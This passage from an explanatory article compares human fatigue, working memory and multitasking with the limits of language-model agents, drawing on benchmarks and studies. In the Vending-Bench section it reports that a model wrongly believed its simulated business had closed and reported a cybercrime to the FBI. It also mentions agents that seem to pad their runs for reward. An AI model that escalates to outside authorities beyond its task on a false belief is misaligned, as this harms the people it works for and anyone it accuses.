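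The agents' pattern of effort is also evidence against steady exhaustion. At the start of a sequence, they needed slightly more turns than on the same goals in isolation because they explored the unfamiliar code widely. From then until about halfway, they needed fewer turns, about 17% fewer at the lowest point, because they could reuse what they had already found. Effort rose later as they tried to repair accumulated faults. Near the end, some agents edited the same files repeatedly, and others stopped early, which may be a habit learned from human text more than a limit.

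Newer models have not closed the gap. In SlopCodeBench, agents extend their own program through a series of checkpoints. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the test, GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, strictly solved 16.33% of checkpoints. It solved 31.63% on a second measure, labelled "iso", which appears to leave out the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. If so, about half of the checkpoints that passed their own tests failed the strict measure because something from an earlier checkpoint was broken.

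### Errors that lead to more errors

Early mistakes can spoil later work by damaging code, but they can also do harm merely by remaining in the text. Sinha and colleagues isolated this second effect with a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly mattered. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

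The null model could explain some of that, but accuracy on individual turns also fell, whether or not the total so far was correct. To find out why, the researchers filled the earlier turns with either all correct answers or a chosen proportion of errors, kept the text the same length, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. As the proportion of errors rose, their accuracy dropped.

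Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same tendency underlies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. Self-conditioning also resembles Gemma 2's drift into the wrong task in the N-back experiments. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, at least until they tire or grow bored.

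The remedies were unlike rest. Removing the earlier turns from the text reduced the effect, and telling a model to check its answers did not fully eliminate it. Qwen3 models trained to produce a chain of thought before each answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every previous answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This matters because most current agents reason this way. But the task was adding numbers, where a model can ignore its old answers and recalculate the sum. An agent working on a software project can't ignore its old decisions, because the code depends on them.

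Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, produced stranger breakdowns. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a fee of $2 a day, over more than 20 million tokens. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money than the one person who tried the task. In one bad run, however, it assumed a delivery had arrived when it hadn't yet, and could not restock the machine. It declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI.

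This looks more like a compounding error than burnout. Once the text stated that the business had closed, every later call started from that statement, and the model took an ordinary $2 charge as evidence of theft. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the context window filled up. Later models have done far better. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year from a starting balance of $500, and in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000. A final balance can't prove that the model's decisions stayed equally good all year, but such a profit would be unlikely if it had collapsed as the earlier model did.

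### Two attempts to measure the decline

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, argue that language models have a measurable fatigue of their own. They define a Fatigue Index, computed at every token, from three signals:

FI = 0.40 × (loss of attention to the prompt) + 0.35 × (abnormal entropy) + 0.25 × (drift)

Entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and drift is the distance between the network's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt. Across nine models, the index identified degraded text well and correlated closely with repetition. Such an index could help stop a model before it fills a page with the same sentence.

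The index may not measure fatigue. A model's attention to the tokens in its window adds up to 100%, so each new token takes some away from the prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token prompt would receive half of it once there were 200 other tokens, and a tenth once there were 1,800. The largest component of the index will therefore tend to rise with length even when the output stays good. The entropy component partly measures the repetition that the index is supposed to predict, because a model that has begun to repeat itself assigns a very high probability to the next token.

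In one of the paper's experiments, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the first step when the input was 1,446 tokens long, but much higher when it was 192 tokens. The model given the longer input would therefore count as exhausted on the main component of the index before it had done any work. The nine models have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading agents, and small models are especially prone to repetition.

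*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closer to testing real agents. It includes a task in which a model must follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at every hop. Seven of the nine models scored 100% at two hops, but none exceeded 33% at sixteen. (The paper's text describes eight models as at or near 100% at two hops, but its table lists the other two at 0% and 20%.) The study used old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so its results are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

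Mittal reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the risk of error accelerates. The drop doesn't establish this, because the averages include runs that had already gone wrong. In these tasks, a wrong balance or a misapplied edit usually makes everything after it wrong, and Mittal notes that agents rarely recovered from a first error. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first error at each of 30 steps, and every step after that error counts as wrong. Its average accuracy would be 76% over the first ten steps and 27% over the last ten, without any increase in risk. A proper test would measure how often agents err at step 25 in runs that were still correct at step 24.

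A more obvious fault is that the paper's projections to well-known benchmarks don't follow from its own formula. They start from a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and a success rate of pⁿ over n steps, and arrive at 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. No other single value of p gives both figures, because 42% over 8 steps requires a p of about 0.90 and 24% over 100 steps requires about 0.99. Averaging the separate curves of easy and hard tasks could produce numbers like these, and the same kind of mixing misled readers of the time-horizon data. In that case the projections depend on the mix of tasks in the study and can't be carried over to other benchmarks.

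Mittal also found that success fell faster with the number of steps when the harness replaced the model's history with a summary of the current state than when the full history stayed in view. Jin and colleagues found a similar effect in much newer models. The penalty for working on their own edits was larger for agents whose history the harness summarised. Summarising removes old errors, but it also removes facts that the agent needs.

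### Runs longer than a working day

Evaluators now let agents work for much longer than a normal human workday. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes a test from September 2026 with 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Each run can last up to 20 hours. The scores cover whole runs, so they don't show whether an agent's work got worse as the run went on.

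In Deng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.3-Codex ran for an average of 18.75 hours per project under OpenHands, a harness that allowed up to 3,000 iterations of the agent's loop on each goal and resumed sessions automatically. It scored 26.47%. Under OpenAI's own harness, it took 8.23 hours and scored 28.88%. The two harnesses differ in more than the time they allow, but the extra ten hours did not come with a higher score. Being able to work 168 hours a week gives an agent an advantage over human researchers only when the additional hours produce sound work.

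When a long run goes badly, the people in charge can restart it, and the effect depends on what they reset. A new conversation gives the model a short text without its old mistakes, but also discards whatever the agent had found out. Deng and colleagues saw Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do much more reading and searching after each major compaction, as it rebuilt its understanding of the project. A person who sleeps on a problem recovers alertness without losing that understanding.

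Restoring the environment helps more, as the jump from 36.5% to 58.9% in Jin and colleagues' experiment shows, but it is also harder in ordinary work. An agent or its supervisor can return to an earlier version of the code at any time, but has to know which version was sound, and the agents in that experiment had not noticed their own omissions. The correct repositories came from the projects' human developers, who had already fixed every bug in the chain.

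## Is an AI agent's working memory limited?

Language models don't have the few-item limit of human working memory, and the leading ones accept about a million tokens at a time. But old information interferes with new information in models much as it does in people. An agent on a long job can also lose a fact completely when the software running it shortens the history.

### The human limit

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat about seven digits, letters or words after hearing them once. He also noticed that what counts as one item depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who hears the letters F, B, I, C, I, A, N, S, A has nine things to remember, or only three if she recognises the American agencies FBI, CIA and NSA. Psychologists call such a familiar group a chunk. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that seven was too high, because people in these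 tests rehearse and group the items. When experimenters prevent this, most adults can hold about four chunks.

People also have to use the information they hold in mind. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974 that working memory consists of small stores and a "central executive" that directs their use. Repeating a phone number mostly tests the stores, but repeating it backwards also requires rearranging the digits while remembering them.

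### What is the counterpart in a model?

An agent's closest equivalent to a memory store is its context window. Text in the window doesn't fade, and the model can draw on any part of it in every forward pass. The closest equivalent to work in progress is the network's internal state, a long list of numbers that the layers build up at each token to represent what they have computed so far. These numbers depend only on the text and the weights, so the model cannot use them to remember anything that the text leaves open.

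*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual digit-span and N-back tests measure a model's use of its context window instead of its working memory, because the items stay in the input. Similarly, a digit-span test would not measure a person's memory if the digits stayed on a screen. The paper recommends testing models on information that is not in their context.

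Tests that keep every item visible are a poor measure of how much information a model can hold, but they can show how well it manipulates information. A person who could see all the letters in a 3-back test would rarely fail it, but many models fail even with every letter in view. Since the letters are still available to them, the error must occur when they look for the right one or use it.

### Repeating digits and reversing them

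Digit span tests distinguish fairly well between the ability to repeat information and the ability to rearrange it. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* tested 15 frontier models, which were among the most capable of their time. The models repeated lists of digits almost perfectly, but their performance fell sharply when they had to reverse the lists. Most of the smaller models that de Langis and colleagues tested had a backward span of only 11 to 20 digits. Reversal shortened their span by more than half, compared with about 30% for people.

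A backward span of 11 is still twice the human figure of about five, but many models do worse. Hou and colleagues tested 54 open models, which repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. When the task was to repeat three digits in reverse, the models were correct 61% of the time and people 96%. A four-item store could not produce this pattern, because it would be too small for nine digits but large enough for three. In the terms used earlier, the four-item store is absent in language models, which instead have difficulty reordering items.

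*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* also found that models with longer backward spans did better on two tests of abstract reasoning, including Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver completes a visual pattern. The paper suggests that backward span measures the "working" part of working memory. The correlation only weakly supports this, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others.

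An agent with a command line can reverse a list of any length with one line of code, much as a person can use pencil and paper, so difficulty with reversal doesn't itself hinder an agent's work. But it is a sign that models have trouble keeping items apart while operating on them, which also appears in common agent tasks, such as tracking a changing value.

### When old information gets in the way

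Proactive interference occurs when older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones, as when a driver walks to yesterday's parking space. In 1957, the psychologist Benton Underwood showed that people in psychology experiments who had already learned many lists forgot most of a new list within a day, while those who had learned few or none remembered most of it.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a version of this experiment for language models, called PI-LLM, which Wang and Sun introduced in 2025. The model reads a stream of updates, each giving a new value to one of several keys, and then must report the latest value of each key. In a billing system, the stream might set one customer's status to "active", then "late", then "disputed", then "paid", with updates about other customers in between. The right answers come last in the stream, just before the question, so they should be easy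 to find.

The models' accuracy still fell towards zero as the old values piled up. The decline was roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(updates per key)

Here a and b are constants that differ between models. The formula implies that accuracy falls about as much when the number of updates rises from 4 to 8 as when it rises from 40 to 80. When the models were wrong, they tended to give an earlier value of the key. Instructions to ignore the earlier updates helped only a little.

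AI models only partly resemble people in this respect. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared proactive interference, in which older information disrupts the recall of newer information, with retroactive interference, which is the reverse. Proactive interference did more damage in all 39 models tested, by an average of 1.73 standard deviations. When people learn pairs of items, psychologists usually find that retroactive interference does more damage. New information mostly made the models fail to retrieve the old value, while old information led them to answer with one of the earliest values.

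More than 97% of the wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty. If a billing agent reports that a customer is "late" when the last update was "paid", its supervisor has no hint that the answer needs checking.

### Why similar items interfere

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that large models pretrained on general text did worse on working-memory tasks as the number of items rose, and that their errors leaned towards recent items. The design of language models doesn't make these errors unavoidable, since the researchers also trained a two-layer network to do such tasks perfectly.

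Xiong and colleagues examined the pretrained models' internal states and found that they represented several items at once in an overlapping, or entangled, form. To answer correctly, a model had to suppress the irrelevant items enough for the right one to stand out, rather than simply copy it from the context.

To test whether this overlap contributed to the errors, the researchers reduced it by suppressing part of the information about the items' identity inside the network while it was running. Performance improved, which suggests that the overlap had caused some of the errors.

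The N-back experiments in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* show more exactly where the process fails. The models had the information needed for the right answer but made little use of it in their decisions. When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads, the units that fetch information from earlier tokens, attended to the right letter in 84% to 93% of cases. When it wrongly accepted a lure, a letter that matched at the wrong distance, its heads usually attended to the lure. But a simple classifier that read the network's internal state detected the wrong distance in 95% of these errors at 2-back and 86% at 3-back.

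Weakening the identity of the non-target letters raised d′ in nearly every case. Typical false-alarm rates fell from 20–30% to about 10%, while the models detected about as many true matches as before. In the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, d′ at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above its normal 2-back score of 2.42. Repeating Xiong and colleagues' narrower intervention on the same family of tasks also helped, but only about a fifth as much. Removing an equally large random part of the state had no effect.

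This intervention is strong evidence about the cause, but it can't serve as a remedy because the experimenter has to specify which letter is the target. Larger models gained more from it than smaller ones, so interference showed no sign of disappearing with size, at least up to 14 billion parameters. The leading models are far larger and might behave differently.

Some psychologists also attribute the human limit to interference, in which the items in working memory all remain available but compete with one another when used. If they are right, people and pretrained language models share both the limit and its cause. If human working memory instead has a fixed number of slots, the models make similar errors for a different reason.

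Even on the first account, the limit is less fixed in machines. After training on the task, the two-layer networks in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* performed about equally well at every level from 1-back to 6-back. Practice is not known to do this for people. Interference in language models therefore seems to result from what they learned from general text, and different training might remove it.

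### Keeping a word secret

People can hold something in mind without saying it aloud. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the other player guesses its letters. The host only has to remember one word, which anyone can do, but a chatbot can fail at it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, running models from late 2025.

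A model that chooses a word in its hidden reasoning has no access to that word on the next turn, because standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning. The model receives only the public conversation, which doesn't contain the word.

Baldelli and colleagues prove that an agent in this position can't host the game reliably. Suppose the board shows _ A _ E, which fits both CAKE and GAME, and the player guesses M. The right reply is "yes" if the word is GAME and "no" if it is CAKE. But the model receives the same text in both cases, so it replies "yes" with the same probability in each and can't be correct every time.

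The proof assumes that the host could have chosen either word. A model that always chose GAME after a given opening could stay consistent by working out the same choice again on every turn, but anyone who knew this pattern would win easily. The researchers' experiments suggest that models don't do this.

They had four open models host the game, with 50 games for each model and setup. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether each of five candidates that fitted the board was its word. A model passed only if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four.

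| What the model received on each turn | Hangman games passed |
|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% |
| Public conversation plus facts retrieved by a memory system | 0–14% |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% |
| A short private note that it rewrote every turn | 76–100% |
| A short private note that it rewrote when it chose to | 12–78% |

Ordinary memory systems didn't help because they save facts from the conversation, and the secret word never appeared there. A private note worked about as well as keeping all the hidden reasoning and took roughly a tenth of the space, usually fewer than 100 tokens. The models did worse when they had to decide when to update the note.

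A private note was not always enough. In a second task, models played a patient with a hidden illness while a simulated medical student asked about symptoms. With a note rewritten every turn, one model passed 96% of these conversations, but Qwen3 32B passed only 18% and tended strongly to give the diagnosis away.

If working memory means holding information that is not in view, a chat model with no private store has no working memory between turns. This makes it worse off than a person, but a small change to the harness fixes the problem. Codex already sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so an agent built this way avoids the Hangman problem until its history grows too long.

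A hidden scratchpad can help with more than games of secrecy. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave and then solve them. Willison points out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the test's default harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% for $19,000 in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The 37-point gap was due to the software around the model, but the scores don't show how much of it came from preserving the reasoning, because the second harness also compacted long conversations.

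### Do long inputs still cause trouble?

Early models with long context windows used them unevenly. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. People similarly recall the first and last words of a list better than those in the middle. In 2025 Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, tested 18 models and found that their accuracy declined as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying out a repeated word. Chroma's report popularized the term "context rot" for this effect.

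The best models of 2026 have overcome much of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives results for a test that hides eight nearly identical requests, called "needles", in a very long conversation. The model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject.

| Length of input | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000–512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
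| 512,000–1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The needles resemble one another, so the test measures interference as well as length. A score of 96.3% means that a leading model can keep eight competing items apart across several novels' worth of text. It may still have trouble with hundreds of competing items, the kind of load that brought accuracy close to zero in PI-LLM. GPT-6 Astra's context window holds a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page. OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra.

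Models still do worse on longer inputs when they must combine many pieces of information. The GraphWalks test fills a model's context window with a list of links between points in a network. In one version, the model must find every point that links directly to a given one. In a harder version, called BFS, it must follow the links outward step by step and list the points it reaches. Agentpedia, summarising Anthropic's own figures, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the easier version with a million tokens of input. On BFS it scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million.

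The gap between the two versions is like the one people show between repeating digits and reversing them. A strong model can look up almost any single fact in a full context window but is less reliable when each lookup depends on earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Anthropic has since released a newer version.

An agent would still need other kinds of memory even if it could perfectly recall everything in its context window. Khan and Lipizzi (2026) point out in *Memory in the Loop* that old text adds to the cost of every step, and that a long enough job will overflow a window of any size.

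### What summaries lose

Compaction can go badly wrong. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a training run for a command-line agent in which the harness requested summaries too long for its own token budget, and 98.3% of the attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history, so agents repeated finished work. The average number of turns per task rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limits.

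A setup error caused this loss, so it isn't typical of compaction that works as intended. The symptoms can still be misleading, because an agent that repeats finished work may look absent-minded or seem to be padding its run to earn more reward. Yang and colleagues warn that penalising long runs would not have helped, because the agents were missing information.

Summaries that the harness produces correctly can also do harm if they come at the wrong time. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent looking for a mushroom that matched a set of clues. A scheduled summary deleted four facts the agent had confirmed, and the agent then guessed "Morel mushroom" instead of the correct "Medusa mushroom". In another experiment, a small model working on competition mathematics summarised its reasoning at fixed intervals. Its answer went from wrong to right 1,486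 times after a summary and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so 40.4% of these changes made the answer worse.

Li and colleagues instead ask the model at intervals whether this is a good moment to compact. They instruct it to compact after finishing part of the problem and to wait if it is in the middle of a derivation. On one set of difficult web searches, this raised the scores of three agents by 5.3 to 9.2 percentage points over no compaction, and generally cut the cost per question by 30% to 70%.

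The largest gain on mathematics was 18.1 points, but most of that may have come from extra reasoning. The model that compacted its work used about 93,000 tokens per question, while the version without compaction used 16,000. On the same test, compaction scored 7.4 points higher than fixed-interval summaries that used about as many tokens.

### Checkpoints and external memory

An agent can also save important facts before its harness discards the rest. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents one tool for recording their plan and the facts they had verified, and another for clearing everything else from the context. They modelled this on "cognitive offloading", the psychologists' term for writing things down to free the mind. Without any training on the new tools, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, improved from 60.2% to 65.0% on 103 research questions, a gain of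 about five questions.

The tools help only a model that can judge what to store, and they did little for a weaker one. Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 19.4% to 20.4% with the tools, then reached 41.6% after the researchers trained it on examples of how to use them. Those examples also taught it how to search the web, so better checkpoints don't explain the whole gain.

The model must also retrieve the right entry later. Khan and Lipizzi had agents plan a trip over six turns with a context window too small for the whole conversation, then tested their recall of five facts. Without external memory, four models of the GPT-5 class recalled none. With a searchable store, they recalled 3.6 to 4.8 on average.

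Every fact the agents missed was in the store, but the search failed to return it because too many similar entries competed for a few places. The agents saved up to 17 items but searched only once, and the search returned eight results, some of them duplicates. When the harness blocked duplicate entries, average recall rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. Storing information outside the context window had moved the competition between entries into the search results.

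Developers have started to build such memory into their products. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details about why a fix failed. It has announced a feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows in Codex and search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. Anthropic reports that file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's results in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved those of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Newer models may therefore be getting better at taking useful notes, though one game is weak evidence.

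People and agents both benefit from notes, but a programmer who loses her notebook still remembers a few things she never thought to write down. An agent has no trace of a fact that its summary, files and searchable logs all omit, and no indication that something is missing. It will have to come across the fact again, unless a developer has used the experience to change the model's weights.

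## Can a language model attend to more than one thing at once?

People take in many sights and sounds at once but usually make one decision at a time. Similarly, a language model takes in its whole input at once but produces its output one token at a time. The resemblance is loose, because the model's limit comes from the design of the network, and the model can largely work around it by writing out intermediate steps.

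### Why people do one thing at a time

The programmer with the billing job can't trace a bug while she follows a meeting, and the same limit appears in tasks that take less than a second. Suppose she has to press one key for a high tone and another for a low tone, and also name a letter that flashes on a screen. She names the letter at her normal speed if it appears well after the tone, but her answer is delayed if it appears only a twentieth of a second after. The psychologist Telford reported this kind of delay in 1931 and called it the psychological refractory period, after the pause a nerve cell needs between signals.

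*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews decades of such experiments. The delay occurs even when people give one response by voice and the other by foot, so it doesn't come from a clash between two hands. It also occurs when the gap between the signals is constant, so surprise can't explain it. It nearly disappears when people can ignore the first signal.

Pashler's explanation is a central bottleneck. Each task has three stages: perceiving the signal, choosing a response and making it. People can perceive one signal while they deal with another, but they can choose only one response at a time, much as a bank with a single teller serves one customer at a time. If P, C and M are the times for the three stages, and the second signal comes a certain gap after the first, then

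second response time = max(P₂, P₁ + C₁ − gap) + C₂ + M₂

If perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 200 and moving 100, each of two tasks takes 400 milliseconds alone. If the second task starts 50 milliseconds after the first, its response takes 550 milliseconds, because its choice must wait 150 milliseconds for the first choice to finish. If the second task used a blurred letter that took 100 milliseconds longer to perceive, the response would still take 550 milliseconds, since the extra time would fall within the wait. Pashler concluded from results of this kind that there is a "stubborn bottleneck" in choosing actions, and probably in retrieving memories too.

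Other psychologists think people can share their capacity between two tasks and do both more slowly. *Parallel and serial task processing in the PRP paradigm* describes an experiment in which Lehle and Hübner told people to handle two tasks either together or in turn. The tasks interfered more when people handled them together, yet people tended to do so when they had no instructions. In a later study, heart rate and skin conductance suggested that handling the tasks in turn took more effort. People could not choose between the two approaches if a strict bottleneck forced them to handle tasks in turn. In *Efficient multitasking*, Fischer and Plessow (2015) conclude that serial and parallel processing are not mutually exclusive.

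Laboratory delays may also be a poor guide to practised skills. *Dual-Task Performance* cites jugglers, pianists and drummers, who do several things at once with no visible loss of performance. But a driver who has to brake while answering a question hasn't practised the two as one skill. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* reports that even pressing a button can delay a second response by half a second or more, which adds about seven metres to the braking distance at 30 miles an hour.

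Pashler also considered cross talk, in which two tasks disrupt each other because they involve similar information. If cross talk is severe, people may choose to do one task at a time, even if their brains could run both together. The same strategy would make sense for a machine whose internal codes overlap.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated the pace of human behaviour as a whole at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

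2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The estimate counts only differences that change the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key adds information but pressing the same key harder does not.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low figure. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, one champion needed about 5.5 seconds to memorize its arrangement. There are roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second. By comparison, the cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

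Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to the change from parallel to serial processing. The eye and the early visual areas of the brain process every part of a scene at once, while later stages handle one task at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that this is because brains evolved to steer a body, which is in one place at a time and needs only one decision about where to go next. This explanation is speculative, and Meister told Scientific American that people's inability to run many thoughts in parallel remains "a deep mystery".

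The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that keep people upright or help them recover from a stumble. Counting those signals would raise the rate enormously, though Sauerbrei accepted the argument for conscious tasks. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had already criticized claims of a constant human rate for relying on simple choices between a few options.

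The figure also depends on what researchers count. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if they count sounds and about 13 if they count words. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for laboratory choices to as many as 50 for recognising objects. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues estimate the narrower capacity of cognitive control at 3 to 4 bits per second. Ten is therefore a rough order of magnitude, but the eye takes in tens of millions of times more than even 50 bits per second.

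### What "attention" means in a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are networks built around an operation called attention. Human attention is selective, so someone who follows one conversation at a party misses most of the others. In a transformer, attention is a weighted lookup over all the tokens so far.

For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key represents what it offers to other tokens, and the value is the information it passes on. To update the current token, the network compares its query, q, with the key, k, of each token up to that point, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values, v, in those proportions:

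weightᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ weightᵢ × vᵢ

The product q·k is large when a query and a key match well, and d is the length of the lists. A billing agent might have the text "Ames is late. Bose is paid. The status of Bose is" in its window. At the last word, the comparison might give "paid" a score of 3, "late" a score of 1 and "Ames" a score of 0. If these were the only tokens, their weights would be 84%, 11% and 4%. The output would then be mostly information from "paid", with a little from the other two.

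The network makes all the comparisons at once instead of checking "Ames" and then "Bose". Each layer also has many attention heads that make these comparisons in parallel with different queries, so one head can find the customer's name while another finds the status. The weights in each head add up to 100%, so a strong match leaves less weight for the other tokens, but it doesn't delay their processing or reduce the capacity of other heads.

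*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that give reasons not to equate human attention with attention in transformers. In networks that process images, the attention operation often behaves more like grouping similar patches than like goal-directed control. The shared name is therefore not enough reason to apply a finding about human attention to a transformer.

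### Where a model has to take turns

A transformer's layers run in order, because each works on the output of the one before. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the N-back experiments, has 80 layers, so every token gets 80 rounds of processing, however hard the question is. A wider network can do more in each round, but it can't add rounds during a forward pass.

The difficulty shows up in problems where each step needs the result of the last. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as the first cup with the third, then the second with the fifth. The ball's position after the fortieth swap depends on its position after the thirty-ninth. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so handle 40 swaps in about six rounds. But each doubling of the list adds a round while the number of layers stays the same, so any fixed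 network that has to answer immediately will fail on a long enough list.

If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each new position depends only on the last written position and one more swap, so no single pass has to do much, however long the list is. In a standard transformer, a result from the last layer can return to the first only through a written token. People do something similar when they do long multiplication on paper, but the paper spares their memory, whereas writing gives the model more rounds of computation.

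In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems that a very shallow kind of circuit can solve. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, such a transformer can't solve the five-cup game for lists of arbitrary length. It can solve the game if it may write one step for each item in its input. With more steps, still growing polynomially with the length of the input, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The theorems don't guarantee that training will find weights that achieve this, and a trained model can still write down a wrong position.

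The remedy makes the work sequential again, because the model can't write the fortieth position until it has written the thirty-ninth. Extra processors can speed up each pass, but they can't run the 40 passes at the same time.

### How much fits into an unwritten answer

Leading models can do a fair amount without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The prompts and required answer formats kept the models from reasoning in text before they answered, which is what "no-CoT" (no chain of thought) means. The researchers calculated time horizons by the method that Kwa and colleagues had used for software tasks.

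Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper about that long. The horizon had doubled about every 373 days across successive models, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time about half as long for agents that could reason in writing. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the later gains in capability to written reasoning.

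The team also measured difficulty in reasoning tokens rather than human time. They gave each question to o3-mini, an older reasoning model, eight times and recorded the fewest tokens it used in a successful attempt. GPT-5.5's horizon on this scale was about 1,500 tokens. Newer networks can thus do internally what an older one had to write out over a page or two.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 carries out three minutes' worth of human steps in one pass, because it may recall a fact that a person would have to derive, or recognise a type of problem that a person would have to work through. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall. Claude Opus 4.7 also estimated many of the human times, although the trend was similar for questions with measured times. The three-minute figure is probably too low in one respect, because reasoning models rarely have to answer so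 abruptly and might do better with more suitable prompts.

### Several tasks in one prompt

A simple way to test a model on more than one task is to put several questions in the same prompt. In 2023 Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues did this with an early OpenAI model and found that it answered up to six questions per prompt about as accurately as one, or more accurately. The questions therefore interfered little with one another. But the model answered them in order, so the result doesn't show that it worked on them simultaneously.

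*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), a paper on in-context learning, offers better evidence that a model can work on more than one task at once. The researchers mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt, such as naming a country's capital and naming its continent. They gave the model a new country without indicating which task to do. The model assigned substantial probability to the right answer for more than one task, so a single forward pass had produced several answers. Only one answer could become the next token, and the model tended to continue with that task afterward.

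Picking each token is the closest a language model comes to Pashler's bottleneck, since many computations run together and then a single choice has to follow. But the human delay comes from the work of choosing, while software picks a token almost instantly. In a model, the length of the first answer delays the second. If the billing agent's supervisor asks two unrelated questions, a 500-token reply to one delays the reply to the other by 500 forward passes, unless the harness sends the questions to separate instances.

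### Mixing up objects

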